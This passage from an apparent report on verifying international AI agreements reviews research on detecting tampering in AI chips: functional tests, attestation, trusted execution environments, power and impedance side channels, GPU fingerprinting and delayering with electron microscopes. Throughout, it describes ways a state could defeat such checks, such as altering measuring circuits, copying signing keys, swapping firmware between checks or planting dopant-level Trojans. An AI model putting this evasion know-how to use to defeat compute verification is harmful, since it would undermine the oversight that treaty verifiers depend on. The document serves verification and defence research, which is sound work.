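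These figures are impressive for testers without the design files, but they measure how many possible triggers the test programs reached, not how many Trojans they would detect. The researchers could look inside their simulation to confirm that an event had occurred. A tester with a real chip sees only its outputs, so they would detect a triggered Trojan only if it noticeably affected those outputs. An adversary that knew the test programs could choose an event they missed as its trigger. A trigger that required a specific 64-bit number would also be much harder to hit than a general event such as a misaligned memory access.

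The method also needs an open design that resembles the chip under test. Hasan and colleagues expect coverage to fall if the chip has features that the open design lacks, such as memory protection. Nvidia could use its own design files to test its GPUs, but a treaty partner would not have those files.

Tests are also more useful if the chip cannot distinguish them from ordinary work. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes recording a random sample of the programs an AI cluster ran and rerunning them on secured chips. This would check, among other things, that the chip's instructions do what the Verifier believes they do.

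Chakraborty and colleagues also keep checking after the initial tests end. A small trusted circuit sends the same input to two or more copies of a device and raises an alarm if the answers differ. Beforehand, some copies go through a random number of tests and the others go through none, so that time bombs set to go off together go off at different times instead. They prove that, with 12 copies, the devices will almost certainly be caught if much more than 1/*T* of the answers are wrong. They conjecture that two copies would be enough.

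The proof holds only if the device's answers do not depend on earlier inputs and the inputs are independent of one another. AI training meets neither condition, because each step builds on the last. Twelve copies of a whole accelerator would also be far too expensive, though twelve copies of a small security circuit might not be.

Designers can also plan for testing from the start. *Private Circuits III* (Dziembowski, Faust and Standaert, 2016) shows how tests can support concrete guarantees for circuits designed to resist Trojans. Chakraborty and colleagues describe one such approach, in which the circuit stops after processing half as many inputs as the maximum number of tests. That limit might suit a device that signs a few messages a day, but is unlikely to suit one that performs a quadrillion operations a second.

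### How attestation works

With attestation, the Verifier asks the chip which firmware it has loaded instead of inferring this from the chip's behaviour. The process starts in the factory, and every step but one requires the Verifier to trust something it cannot check from the chip's report.

| Step | What happens | What the Verifier takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Key | The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip, or the chip generates one; the manufacturer records the matching public key | Nobody else has the secret key |
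| 2. Measurement | At start-up, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the firmware it loads | The measuring circuits and permanent start-up code are intact |
| 3. Challenge | The Verifier sends a fresh random number | Nothing, since the Verifier chooses the number |
| 4. Signature | The chip signs the fingerprint together with the random number | The chip will sign only a genuine measurement |
| 5. Identity | The Verifier checks the signature and the manufacturer's certificate for the key | The manufacturer certifies only genuine chips |
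| 6. Comparison | The Verifier compares the fingerprint with a reference value | The reference value is correct and the approved firmware is safe |

The fingerprint in step 2 is a hash, a short number calculated from a file. Changing even one bit of the file produces a completely different hash. The chip usually loads several programs in turn, and it combines their hashes in a protected register. If *R* is the register's current value and *H* is the hash function, loading the next program changes the register to

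*R*′ = *H*(*R*, *H*(next program)).

Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so a program that loads later can add to the record but cannot set the register to the value it would have had if a different program had loaded earlier. The random number in step 3 prevents the Recipient from reusing a report it saved before changing the firmware.

Nvidia's H100 has its own attestation chain, according to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026). TEEs, or trusted execution environments, are protected areas inside a processor. The server's main processor can combine the GPU's report with its own, so the Verifier receives evidence about both.

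### Why a valid signature is not proof of an intact chip

Steps 2 and 4 depend on intact silicon. The Verifier sees only the firmware's fingerprint, a number that the chip calculates. If the Recipient altered the measuring circuit so that it always produced the approved fingerprint, the chip could run any firmware and still send a report with a genuine signature, the right random number and the expected fingerprint.

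A valid signature proves only that the signer could use the secret key. It is no evidence that the chip is unaltered, or even that a chip produced the report. Gloria Z points out that anyone who has a device's key, or who can certify a new key, could in principle sign a report on any firmware without having the device.

Someone may have copied the key before the Recipient gets the chip. *ZTEE*, a post about hardware supply chains by the blockchain research organisation Flashbots, explains that manufacturers often generate a key outside the chip and then write it in. Whoever generated the key can keep a copy. As many as ten parties may handle a chip during packaging, testing and other steps before delivery, and some might be able to extract a key from a chip that is not yet fully protected.

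A chip can avoid the first problem by generating its own key. Flashbots suggests that it could do this after reaching its operator, so that nobody who handled the chip earlier could have stolen the key. This would protect a customer who distrusts the supply chain. It is less suitable when the operator is the suspect, because the Verifier would have no record from before handover to show that the new key belonged to a genuine chip.

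The Verifier can cancel a stolen key once it learns of the theft, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* does not treat theft as a permanent weakness. But a Recipient that has copied a key will try to hide the theft. The Verifier might notice if the original chip and the copy both responded to the same challenge, so a careful Recipient would make sure that only one did.

A cluster may also mix compliant and altered chips, in which case the compliant chips may report accurately on their own work while the altered ones exchange data without recording it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that each compliant chip could require every other chip in its cluster to present a certificate signed by the Verifier. This would exclude chips without the certificate, but not an altered chip that still had one.

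### Firmware that reports on itself

During start-up, each program measures the next, but no earlier program measures the first. If the first one is malicious, it can report the approved fingerprint for itself and for everything it loads afterwards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* compares this with a problem the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in 1984. A compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, could secretly add a backdoor to other programs. It could also copy this behavior into any new version of itself, so inspecting the compiler's source code would reveal nothing.

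The first program is often permanent code written into the chip during manufacture. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says the Verifier may have to remove the chip's layers and scan the memory where this code is stored to check it independently. Ideally, the Verifier would scan only the first program, since that program could then check the others. According to the paper, attestation alone should still catch less sophisticated changes to the firmware.

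The Verifier also needs a trustworthy reference value for step 6. The US government can ask Nvidia for one, but a Chinese inspector may not trust Nvidia's answer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that both parties could simulate a compliant start-up together, on a system that keeps the Recipient's code private, and record the resulting fingerprint. They would need some other reason to trust that system, since relying on its own attestation would raise the same problem.

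Even a correct reference value shows only that the chip loaded the approved firmware, not that the firmware is safe. If the source code is public and the developer has made the build reproducible, anyone can compile the code and check that the result has the same fingerprint. They can then look for flaws in the code, although this is harder when the software is as complex and secret as a leading AI company's.

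The fingerprint may also omit a setting that affects how the program behaves, so a program with an approved fingerprint can still behave differently. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system in which the security firm Trail of Bits emphasised incomplete measurements as a source of vulnerabilities.

### Keeping the approved firmware in place

An ordinary attestation describes what the chip loaded at startup. A Recipient might load approved firmware for a check and replace it afterwards, so the Verifier needs evidence about the time between checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists several possible sources of this evidence.

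Many chips let their owner turn off secure boot. A firmware update could remove that option, but earlier attempts by hardware vendors had flaws that people exploited.

A chip could instead have a counter that only goes up, advancing on every clock cycle in which the chip runs without approved firmware. Any increase between two checks would show that the chip had run that way. The counter would need enough bits that it could not reach its maximum and return to zero. At two billion cycles a second, a 32-bit counter would return to zero in about two seconds, while a 64-bit counter would take 292 years.

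The Verifier could also demand attestations at random times, giving the Recipient too little time to reload the approved firmware before replying. If the demands arrive once an hour on average, the chance that a Recipient running other firmware for *t* hours receives no demand is e^(−*t*). That is 92 per cent for five minutes and about one in 3,000 for eight hours. Random demands would therefore be much better at detecting a training run that lasts for weeks than a brief change. They require a connection to the chip, which may be impossible if the data centre is cut off from outside networks for security.

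If the chip is supposed to stay switched on, the Verifier could send it an encrypted password at start-up. The chip would keep the password in memory that is erased when the power goes off. By returning the password later, the chip would show that it had not restarted, provided the Recipient had not copied the password.

All these methods rely on the chip that may have been altered. An altered counter could stay at zero, and a computer with a copied key could answer a surprise demand. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also suggests electricity meters outside the chip. A meter that the Verifier controls would be harder to falsify, but it would show only that the chip was operating, not which firmware it was running. The methods are more useful together because a cheat has to keep several kinds of false evidence consistent, as Gloria Z notes about random challenges and outside measurements.

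### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment isolates a program and its data from the rest of the computer, usually by encrypting them in memory. It also uses attestation to show an outsider which program it has loaded. Cloud companies sell this as confidential computing, which lets customers rent a server without allowing its operator to read their data. Apple, Google and WhatsApp use similar designs for private AI services.

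Academic researchers showed in 2025 that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the protections of confidential-computing hardware. AMD excludes such attacks from its threat model, so the data centre's operator is mostly responsible for preventing them. Gloria Z observes that cameras and locked cages normally help keep a dishonest employee away from the hardware. These measures don't help a Verifier if the Recipient owns the building and controls the cameras.

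Gloria Z, who wrote the post during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that today's trusted execution environments are too vulnerable to use for verifying a treaty, but she thinks most of the security problems can be fixed. She worries more about the difficulty of auditing hardware and the need to trust a few manufacturers with the keys. She recommends open chip designs that rivals can inspect.

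She also points out that even if every attestation were accurate, a report from one isolated environment on a server would give no information about others running alongside it. An operator could therefore attest to an approved AI service while using some of the same chips for something else. In a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, 1 per cent of the capacity would reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict limit in a treaty proposed by the institute, in a little under four months.

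Her optimism rests partly on commercial demand. Companies already want to prove to customers that their AI services are private, so they have a reason to pay for better security and auditing. That demand should help against dishonest cloud operators. It is less likely to produce chips that can withstand attacks by a state, and she acknowledges that companies would gain little from that level of defense.

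*Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more pessimistic about existing chips. It predicts that their security features will have flaws that nobody can fix without a major effort, possibly including replacing millions of chips. It cites a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to break an Intel security module with a high security certification. But it also notes that iPhones have become much harder to break into since the early 2010s, and that publicly known methods now work only on phones whose software is several years out of date.

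For attestation to work, the paper requires secure boot to be at least tamper-evident. Unless the chip can also prevent tampering, the paper calls for inspections of randomly chosen devices. Inspectors would then have to look for physical signs of alteration without relying on the chip's own report.

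## Measuring power, emissions and electrical fingerprints

Even a chip that gives correct answers and signs valid reports draws power, emits radio waves and takes time to compute. An engineer can measure these side channels without damaging the chip or relying on its reports. Adding, removing or rewiring part of the circuit should alter the measurements slightly, but temperature, age and small differences between chips of the same model also affect them.

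Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues (2007) proposed looking for hardware Trojans in this way in *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting*. They adapted a technique that codebreakers used to extract secrets from chips. It works as follows:

1. Measure a few chips from a batch while they run a fixed workload, recording their power draw, temperature or electromagnetic emissions.
2. Combine the measurements into a statistical profile that allows for noise.
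3. Take those few chips apart to confirm that they are genuine.
4. Run the same workload on all the other chips, and flag any whose measurements fall too far outside the profile.

In simulations of power draw, Agrawal and colleagues could detect Trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the main circuit. They cautioned that finding even smaller ones in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require changes to chip design, and an H100 has 80 billion transistors.

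### The smallest change a test can detect

*A Survey Report on Hardware Trojan Detection by Multiple-Parameter Side-Channel Analysis* (2023) breaks down a chip's measured power as

measured power = switching power + leakage + measurement noise + Trojan power.

Leakage is current that flows even when nothing is switching. The tester can measure only the total, so the Trojan's share has to stand out from the normal variation in the rest. Much of that variation comes from process variation, the small differences between transistors that manufacturing can't eliminate.

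Suppose unaltered chips draw μ watts on average during the test, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of *s*. The tester flags a chip if its measured power *x* is too high:

*x* > μ + *ks*.

The tester chooses *k*. A real test would also flag unusually low power and would combine many measurements, but it would involve the same trade-off. If the measurements follow a bell curve, a change that adds 4*s* to the power gives these results:

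| Threshold *k* | Unaltered chips flagged | Altered chips missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 per cent | 2.3 per cent |
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 16 per cent |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 50 per cent |

A Verifier with thousands of chips to test needs a fairly high threshold, because even rare false alarms add up. It can limit false alarms to one unaltered chip in 1,000 and misses to one altered chip in 20 only if the change is at least 4.7*s*.

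Taking more measurements reduces *s*, but only up to a point. If chips differ from one another by σ_c, each reading has noise of σ_n, and the tester averages *n* readings, then

*s* = √(σ_c² + σ_n²/*n*).

Suppose chips differ by 2 watts and each reading has 1 watt of noise. With one reading, the smallest detectable change is about 10.6 watts. With 100 readings it is still 9.5 watts, because averaging reduces the noise but not the differences between chips.

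*Hardware Trojan Detection Using Controlled Circuit Aging* (2020) notes that those differences become more pronounced as the features on chips shrink, and can cancel out the deviation a Trojan causes. The 2023 survey describes one power-based method that runs into difficulty when the Trojan is about 0.5 per cent of the circuit or smaller. That threshold is much larger than the change Agrawal and colleagues detected in simulation.

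### Finding a trustworthy reference

The tester also needs to know what an unaltered chip looks like. Agrawal and colleagues get their reference by destroying a few chips from the batch, which assumes that the rest of the batch started out the same. A supplier such as Nvidia can keep samples from the production line, but a treaty partner has only the chips that the Recipient provides. If all of those chips contain the same change, comparing them will not reveal it.

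One alternative is to calculate the reference signature by simulation. *Parasitic Circus* (2024) reports that simulated signatures could reliably separate genuine circuit boards from tampered or counterfeit ones. But a board is far simpler than a processor, and accurately simulating a processor would require its design files.

Another option is to compare a chip with itself. *Variability aware Golden Reference Free methodology for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2022) describes this as self-referencing, which needs no reference chip and reduces the effect of differences between chips. A GPU contains more than a hundred copies of the same core, so a tester could investigate any core that drew more power than its neighbours on the same task. This comparison would miss a change repeated in every core, and a security circuit that appears only once on the chip has no copy to compare it with.

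### A baseline from before handover

A supplier that measures every device before delivery can later compare each one with its own record, an advantage that most research on Trojans does not assume. The permanent differences between chips then cancel out. What remains is noise in the two sets of readings and any drift in the chip since the baseline, which can be written as σ_d:

*s* = √(2σ_n²/*n* + σ_d²).

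In the earlier example, with 100 readings each time and no drift, the smallest detectable change falls from 9.5 watts with a separate reference chip to about 0.7 watts. If drift varies by half a watt from chip to chip, the smallest detectable change rises to about 2.5 watts.

The Verifier can control the temperature if the device comes back to its laboratory. Ageing is harder to control, because transistors change with use and the Recipient decides how hard the chip works. The Verifier could run spare chips for the same number of years to estimate normal ageing, but a chip that had trained models day and night might age differently. *Implementation-Based Design Fingerprinting for Robust IC Fraud Detection* (Shey, Karimi and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that allows for ageing, noise and process variation, although it focuses on dishonest foundries. Repairs can also change the measurements,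 and a new heat sink or a move to another board might change them more than a small edit to the silicon.

Even if the baseline is secret, the Recipient can measure the chip on arrival, alter it and measure it again. If the Recipient knows the Verifier's workloads and instruments, it can then tell whether the Verifier's tests would detect the change. The Verifier therefore also has to keep secret which workloads it recorded, and ideally record many more than it will use.

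A treaty partner that never held the chips could take a baseline at its first inspection. Later tests might reveal new changes, but the baseline would include any alterations the Recipient had already made.

### Impedance sensing

Power measurements work best when the altered circuit is active. A group at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, including Tahoura Mosavirik and Shahin Tajik, has developed tests that can also detect dormant changes. The tests measure impedance, which is how strongly a circuit opposes an alternating current. They can detect dormant changes because a powered transistor affects the impedance of the chip's power supply network even when it isn't switching.

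The group first tested circuit boards. *Toward High-Confidence System-Level Tamper Detection using Impedance Sensing* (Mosavirik, Schaumont and colleagues, 2022) measured two sets of ten genuine boards to learn how much they normally vary, then compared them with boards that had cut connections, short circuits or missing parts.

Mosavirik, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Silicon Echoes*, applied the idea to chips. They sent a radio-frequency signal into the power supply network and measured how much of it came back. If *S* is the reflected signal divided by the original, the impedance is

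*Z* = 50 × (1 + *S*) / (1 − *S*) ohms,

where 50 ohms is the impedance of the measuring instrument. Both *S* and *Z* have a size and a phase, so the tester gets two measurements at each frequency. Low frequencies mostly reveal the board, middle frequencies the package and high frequencies the silicon.

The researchers programmed 28-nanometre AMD FPGAs with an encryption circuit and tested three dormant Trojans, each 1.8 to 2.9 per cent the size of that circuit. All three were detectable on a single chip. For the largest, the difference from the genuine circuit at around 1.66 gigahertz was 26 times the difference between repeated measurements of the genuine circuit. At around 338 megahertz, it was less than three times the difference between repeated measurements, so the choice of frequency matters a great deal.

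To check that variation between chips did not hide this effect, they compared three boards using a method that tolerates small shifts in the shape of a curve. Under their decision rule, the tester measures the distance between every pair of genuine chips and takes the largest as the threshold. A suspect chip counts as altered if its distances from the genuine chips all exceed the threshold, and as genuine if none do. If only some do, the majority decides.

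The Trojan produced larger distances than normal variation did, but three boards are too few to estimate an error rate. Even if three unaltered chips pass a test, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The conditions also favoured detection, because the boards had a direct connection to the chip's power supply and lacked the capacitors that normally smooth it, and the researchers had stopped the chip's clock.

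They made the changes by reprogramming the FPGA, which left the silicon and package untouched. A Recipient using an ion beam would have to open the package, which might make the alteration easier to detect. But the alteration might change only one or two connections, and Mosavirik and colleagues acknowledge that a single altered transistor might not be detectable. They argue that a larger change would be very difficult to disguise because the disguise would have to work at every frequency, but they did not test this against an opponent.

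### Sensors inside the package

The same group also built the measuring instrument into the chip. *ImpedanceVerif* (Mosavirik, Schaumont and Tajik, 2023) used circuits on an FPGA to vary the FPGA's current draw and measure the resulting changes in voltage. This needs no laboratory equipment, so a device could check itself in the field.

In *BackMon*, Mosavirik and Tajik (2024) used such a sensor to detect preparations for attacks through the back of a chip. They tested a 16-nanometre AMD chip with a built-in FPGA. They scanned it 110 times, repeated the scans on another day and found no difference greater than 2.12 thousandths of an ohm, which they used as the threshold at room temperature. They then switched off the fan, removed it, and took off the heat sink and heat spreader. They could detect every step at each of four temperatures between −5 and 45 °C by comparing scans with a baseline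 for that temperature.

This is close to what a Verifier would do after handover, since it compares a device with its own earlier measurements. But the tests took place only days apart and did not cover ageing. The sensor's sensitivity could also cause false alarms in a data centre, for example when a fan fails. Mosavirik and Tajik argue, but did not test, that an attacker could not restore the original measurements by gluing the parts back on, because the glue and position would differ slightly. If they are right, replacing a heat sink for legitimate reasons would also trigger an alarm.

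*ChipletQuake* (Monfared, Safa and Tajik, 2025) tested hardware built more like an AI accelerator, an AMD package containing three FPGA chiplets and high-bandwidth memory. It used one chiplet to test its neighbours through their shared power network. This method detected a dormant Trojan in the next chiplet. It also detected a change from 129 to 133 connections between two chiplets, made to imitate tampering with the layer that joins them.

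They compared two sets of measurements with a *t*-test, which divides the difference between the averages by the uncertainty in that difference:

*t* = (*x̄*₁ − *x̄*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂).

Monfared and colleagues treated any *t*-value above 4.5 or below −4.5 as a real difference. This threshold is common in hardware security, but crossing it doesn't establish that someone has tampered with the chip. Suppose a slight rise in temperature shifts an unaltered chip's average by a fifth of a standard deviation. With 500 measurements in each set, *t* is about 3.2 and the chip passes, but with 2,000, *t* is about 6.3 and it fails. Monfared and colleagues did not report how often the test would miss an altered chip or flag an unaltered one.

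*ChipletQuake* uses a random combination of sensors, locations and frequencies for each check and compares the result with earlier measurements. This makes false answers harder to prepare and protects against replaying old ones, but the Verifier still has to trust the chiplet that takes the measurements. The Verifier can avoid this problem by bringing its own instrument.

### Fingerprints that identify a chip

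The process variation that obscures small changes can also identify individual chips. A physical unclonable function, or PUF, is a circuit or measurement whose result depends on this random variation. The Verifier sends a challenge, such as a number that sets the test conditions, and the chip returns a response. The Verifier records the responses to many challenges before handover and uses each challenge only once afterward. Even the original manufacturer could not deliberately make a second chip that gave the same responses. Some protective enclosures use the same principle with the material around a device.

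*CPU-Auth* (2026) explains that a useful fingerprint must differ between chips and stay the same over time. It describes hardware fingerprints as cheaper and easier to deploy widely than dedicated security hardware, but inherently less secure.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tested the idea on 24 Nvidia H200s rented through a cloud service. According to the think tank IFP, the H200 is essentially an H100 with more memory and the same main die. Tee and Happel's program makes the GPU's cores race to increase a shared counter. Small physical differences affect the order in which the cores reach the counter, and that order forms the fingerprint. The challenge number changes the delays, so the Recipient can't reuse an old result.

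They ran the program ten times on each GPU for each of two challenge numbers. Eight runs served as the registered record and two as later checks. The closest registered match came from the correct GPU 98.8 per cent of the time, and 100 per cent of the time when they used the better match from a pair of runs (95 per cent confidence interval 98.5 to 100 per cent).

The result is encouraging, but every GPU in the test was already on the register. A Verifier also has to reject substitutes it has never seen. Any substitute will have a closest match on the register, so the Verifier would need to set a maximum distance for accepting a match. The reported accuracy does not show how many substitutes would fall within that distance. Tee and Happel have also not yet shown that the fingerprint survives transport, restarts and changes in temperature. They expect to need more measurements per chip as the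 number of GPUs grows, because 24 GPUs give 276 pairs to tell apart and 10,000 give about 50 million.

The fingerprints were meant to secure location checks, since a Recipient that answered with a copied key would also have to imitate the chip's fingerprint. But each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so a Recipient that made it just 1 per cent faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel 4,350 kilometres and back. The Verifier therefore needs to know the fastest possible running time very accurately. Tee and Happel identify faster programs and simulated GPUs as threats that need further testing, and suggest keeping several fingerprinting programs in reserve.

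Other work from 2026 supports the claim that GPUs of the same model differ measurably. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* compares how long each core takes to reach the shared L2 cache on two Nvidia L40s. The average times were nearly the same, at 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles, but the pattern across the cores distinguished the two GPUs every time. Part of the difference probably comes from which cores are disabled, since each L40 uses only 142 of the 144 cores on its die.

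*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a fingerprint that remained stable under heavy load, but it compares two different Nvidia products, which are easier to tell apart than two units of the same product. The fingerprint in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) identifies only the class of GPU. It could reveal that a cheaper model had been sold as an expensive one, but not that one H100 had been swapped for another.

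### The same chip may still be an altered chip

A matching fingerprint shows that the Verifier is probably dealing with the chip it registered, but not that the chip is unchanged. Tee and Happel's fingerprint depends on how quickly the cores reach a shared counter. If a Recipient edited the circuit that checks firmware signatures, the cores could still reach the counter in the same order. Researchers would have to alter some registered GPUs and test them again to find out which changes the fingerprint can detect, and neither the H200 nor the L40 experiment did this.

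Fingerprints are therefore most useful against substitution. They could expose a lookalike even if it came from the original factory and contained a copied key, as long as the Recipient could not simulate the original chip's responses. To detect alterations, the Verifier needs measurements that depend on the security circuits.

### From small chips to AI accelerators

None of the experiments in the table involved an opponent who tried to evade the test.

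| Work | Devices | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrawal and colleagues | Simulated circuits | Trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the circuit | Detected in simulation |
| *Silicon Echoes* | Three FPGA boards | Dormant Trojans, 1.8 to 2.9 per cent of an encryption circuit | All three detected on one chip; one also tested across the boards |
| *BackMon* | One FPGA board | Fan switched off; cooling parts removed | Every step detected at four temperatures |
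| *ChipletQuake* | One package with several chiplets | Dormant Trojan; four extra connections | Both detected; no error rates |
| Tee and Happel | 24 H200 GPUs | None; tested identity only | 98.8 per cent correct, or 100 per cent with paired runs |

The fingerprinting results come from real AI accelerators, but the results on alterations do not. A change one ten-thousandth the size of an H100 could still involve 8 million transistors, enough for as many as 200 of the security blocks Petrie proposes for future chips. An ion-beam edit might disable just one block. If an H100 draws 700 watts, spread evenly across its transistors, a block of 40,000 transistors accounts for about a third of a milliwatt, and ordinary drift could easily hide the loss of that much power.

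This comparison somewhat understates what the tests can do, because the tester doesn't have to measure the whole chip at once. The tester could leave most cores idle, run only the security functions and hold a small probe near the relevant circuits. Nvidia could do this much more easily than an outside inspector because it has the design files. Even then, a skilled designer can hide a dormant Trojan from side-channel fingerprinting, as Jin and Sullivan found in *Real-Time Trust Evaluation in Integrated Circuits*.

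Signs that someone has opened the package may carry over to accelerators better than signs of the edit itself, because removing a heat spreader is a large physical change no matter how many transistors the chip has. But an accelerator has a much bigger cooling system and power supply than the boards in these experiments, and the Verifier would first have to measure how much both vary over years of normal use and repair.

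## Looking inside the chip

A dormant circuit may draw almost no power and leave the chip's outputs unchanged, but it still takes up space in the silicon. An inspector who could see every transistor and wire could look for it without having to guess what triggers it. *Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging* (2016) calls a direct image of the layout the most exhaustive way to detect tampering.

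Companies already take chips apart to diagnose failures or gather evidence for patent lawsuits. This destroys the chip, so the Verifier learns about one device and has to infer the condition of the rest. X-ray imaging can leave a chip intact, but it is either too coarse to show the smallest parts of an AI chip or too slow to cover all of it.

### Taking a chip apart

Destructive analysis recovers a chip's circuit by removing its layers one at a time. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: From Silicon to Netlist and Beyond*, reviewed 187 papers on working out a circuit from a finished device. They and *CRESS* (2026) describe roughly the same process:

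1. Open the package and take out the die. An advanced package may hold several dies under one metal lid.
2. Cut one chip across all its layers. The exposed edge shows the material and thickness of each layer, which helps the laboratory choose how to remove them.
3. Remove the top layer of another chip, keeping the surface flat and stopping before the layer below is damaged.
4. Photograph the exposed layer with a scanning electron microscope, which sweeps a beam of electrons across the surface and builds up an image pixel by pixel. Each image covers a small area, so one layer may need up to 1,000 of them.
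5. Repeat for every layer, join the overlapping images and line up the layers.
6. Use image-recognition software to pick out the wires, the transistors and the vias, which are vertical connections between layers.
7. Trace the connections to produce a netlist, a list of the chip's logic gates and how they connect.
8. Compare the result with the claimed design.

A Verifier with the design files can skip the netlist and compare the images with the layout the designer sent to the foundry. Without the files, it can compare the images with those of a reference chip, if it has one.

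Mistakes at any step carry over to the next. Dust can hide part of the circuit, and uneven polishing can leave residue in one place and wear through the layer in another. Thin, closely spaced wires are hard to tell apart. *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) reports that machine learning now picks out complex structures better than older software, but that accuracy is still a problem. Machine learning needs many labelled examples, but companies rarely let anyone publish real images of their chips. A system trained on one chip often does poorly on another.

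Even if the software misread only one transistor in a million on an H100, it would make 80,000 mistakes, and the Verifier would have to tell each one from a real alteration. Karadağ and colleagues think fully automatic recognition will remain unrealistic, so people will have to correct the results by hand.

They also say that perfect results require several samples of the same chip, because the laboratory can't undo a mistake in preparing one. If it scratches a wire on one chip, it can look at the same wire on another. Comparing chips works well for finding a change that the manufacturer built into every chip, but less well when the Recipient may have altered only some of them. The second chip may show an intact wire where the Recipient cut the first one, and the laboratory could then mistake the cut for its own damage.

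Published research also lags well behind current AI chips. Most of the papers that state which manufacturing generation they studied cover chips of 180 to 28 nanometres, which date from 1999 to 2010. Only four cover chips with FinFETs, the fin-shaped transistors that arrived around 2012 and that the H100 uses. None covers the transistors that began to replace FinFETs around 2022. Karadağ and colleagues tried to reproduce the key results of the papers that had published their tools or data, and succeeded for only seven of 30.

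Governments may be able to do more than this research suggests. The equipment costs millions of dollars, and its main users work in national security and supply-chain assurance and have little reason to publish. But a treaty partner would struggle to rely on a secret method, because it could not show the other side how it had reached an accusation.

### A chip can match a bad design

Imaging can show whether the silicon matches the claimed design, but it can't show by itself whether that design is free of hidden functions. If Nvidia had put a backdoor in its own design files, a perfect scan would only confirm that the chip matched those files.

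An American Verifier working with Nvidia trusts the designer and wants to know what the Recipient did to the chip after delivery. A match with the original layout would be enough, so the Verifier has little need to search the design for backdoors. A Chinese inspector in an American data centre, or a Chinese buyer worried about Nvidia, would have to check the design too.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* splits the work into several comparisons. The Verifier first checks that the manufactured layout precisely matches the claimed layout, then that the claimed layout corresponds to the claimed netlist and contains no extra analogue parts. The second check can be done by extracting the circuit from the layout or by rerunning the software that turned the designers' code into a layout. However, that software can produce a different layout each time, and rerunning it may take a lot of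 computing power, since designing a modern chip can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

The Verifier still has to look for flaws and backdoors in the design. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design has certain properties, could help with a small security circuit, but it is labour-intensive and hard to apply to complex designs. The Verifier also has to know which properties to prove, and a backdoor may violate one that nobody thought to specify.

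Any of this would require the designer to disclose a good deal. Harack and colleagues expect intense resistance from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, whose lead depends partly on trade secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that disclosure may be less harmful than it seems, partly because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI chip designs. This is unlikely to persuade Nvidia, because theft by one rival would not give it a reason to share the designs with others.

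### An experiment with 40 planted changes

*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, which Endres Puschner, Thorben Moos and colleagues published in 2023, reports one of the few public tests of whether imaging can detect hidden changes to a chip. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes the test. Moos had designed several chips for his doctorate and had them manufactured in four generations, at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. He couldn't alter the finished chips, so he made small changes to the design files. His colleagues then compared the altered files with images of the real chips, without knowing what to look for or where.

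The researchers photographed the chips' lowest layers, which contain the standard cells, small ready-made groups of transistors that each perform a simple logical function. Software compared the cells one by one with the design. It found 37 of the 40 changes, including every change in the three older generations. The three it missed were all in the 28-nanometre generation.

The software also flagged about 500 unaltered cells out of more than 1.5 million, or roughly one in 3,000. Most of these false alarms also came from the 28-nanometre chip (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026, *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*).

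A few people can check 500 cells by eye. If an AI chip has a billion standard cells and the false-alarm rate stays the same, the software would flag about 330,000 of them, and checking each for a minute would take about 5,500 hours. A government could assign 30 people and finish in about five weeks. But the false-alarm rate would probably be higher, since performance was already getting worse at 28 nanometres and the H100 is from a much later generation.

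The H100 is also far larger. According to Help Net Security's *How to combat hardware Trojans by detecting microchip manipulations*, the researchers inspected about two square millimetres of the chip it pictures. An H100 die measures 814 square millimetres, about 400 times that area. A surface that size is also harder to keep flat and clean, and on the 28-nanometre chip, one speck of dust or a hair could hide a whole row of cells.

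Puschner and colleagues hoped that a clean room, a microscope designed for chips and better software would close the gap. Dorschel and colleagues have since tested the software part on the same images. Their method compares the positions of the vias in each cell rather than whole pictures, and averages many examples of each type of cell to remove noise. It found all the planted changes, including those the original software had missed. It produced fewer false alarms on three of the four chips, but more on the 65-nanometre chip because it misclassified bright flaws in the images as vias.

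They also found that some cells with different functions look nearly the same in such images, especially in the smallest generation, so sharper images alone would not make every substitution visible. Designers can avoid this problem by leaving those cells out. On a 28-nanometre processor design, doing so increased the area by 0.013 per cent and had a similarly small effect on speed and power. A future AI chip could therefore be much easier to inspect with almost no effect on its size, speed or power, though this would not help with chips already in data centres.

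The planted changes are a good model of tampering before or during manufacture, such as a state might do if it controlled a factory and built lookalike chips. They are less useful for judging what a Recipient could do to a finished chip, because an ion beam can't swap one standard cell for another, and ion-beam edits would mostly be in layers above the ones the Bochum team photographed. A cut or deposit with no counterpart in the design might well be easier to recognise than a swapped cell, provided the Verifier images the right layer, but the experiment did not include any such edits.

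### Changes that leave the shapes alone

Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues proposed in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2014) that a manufacturer could alter a circuit without changing the visible shapes of its wires and transistors. The manufacturer would change the circuit's dopants, the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties.

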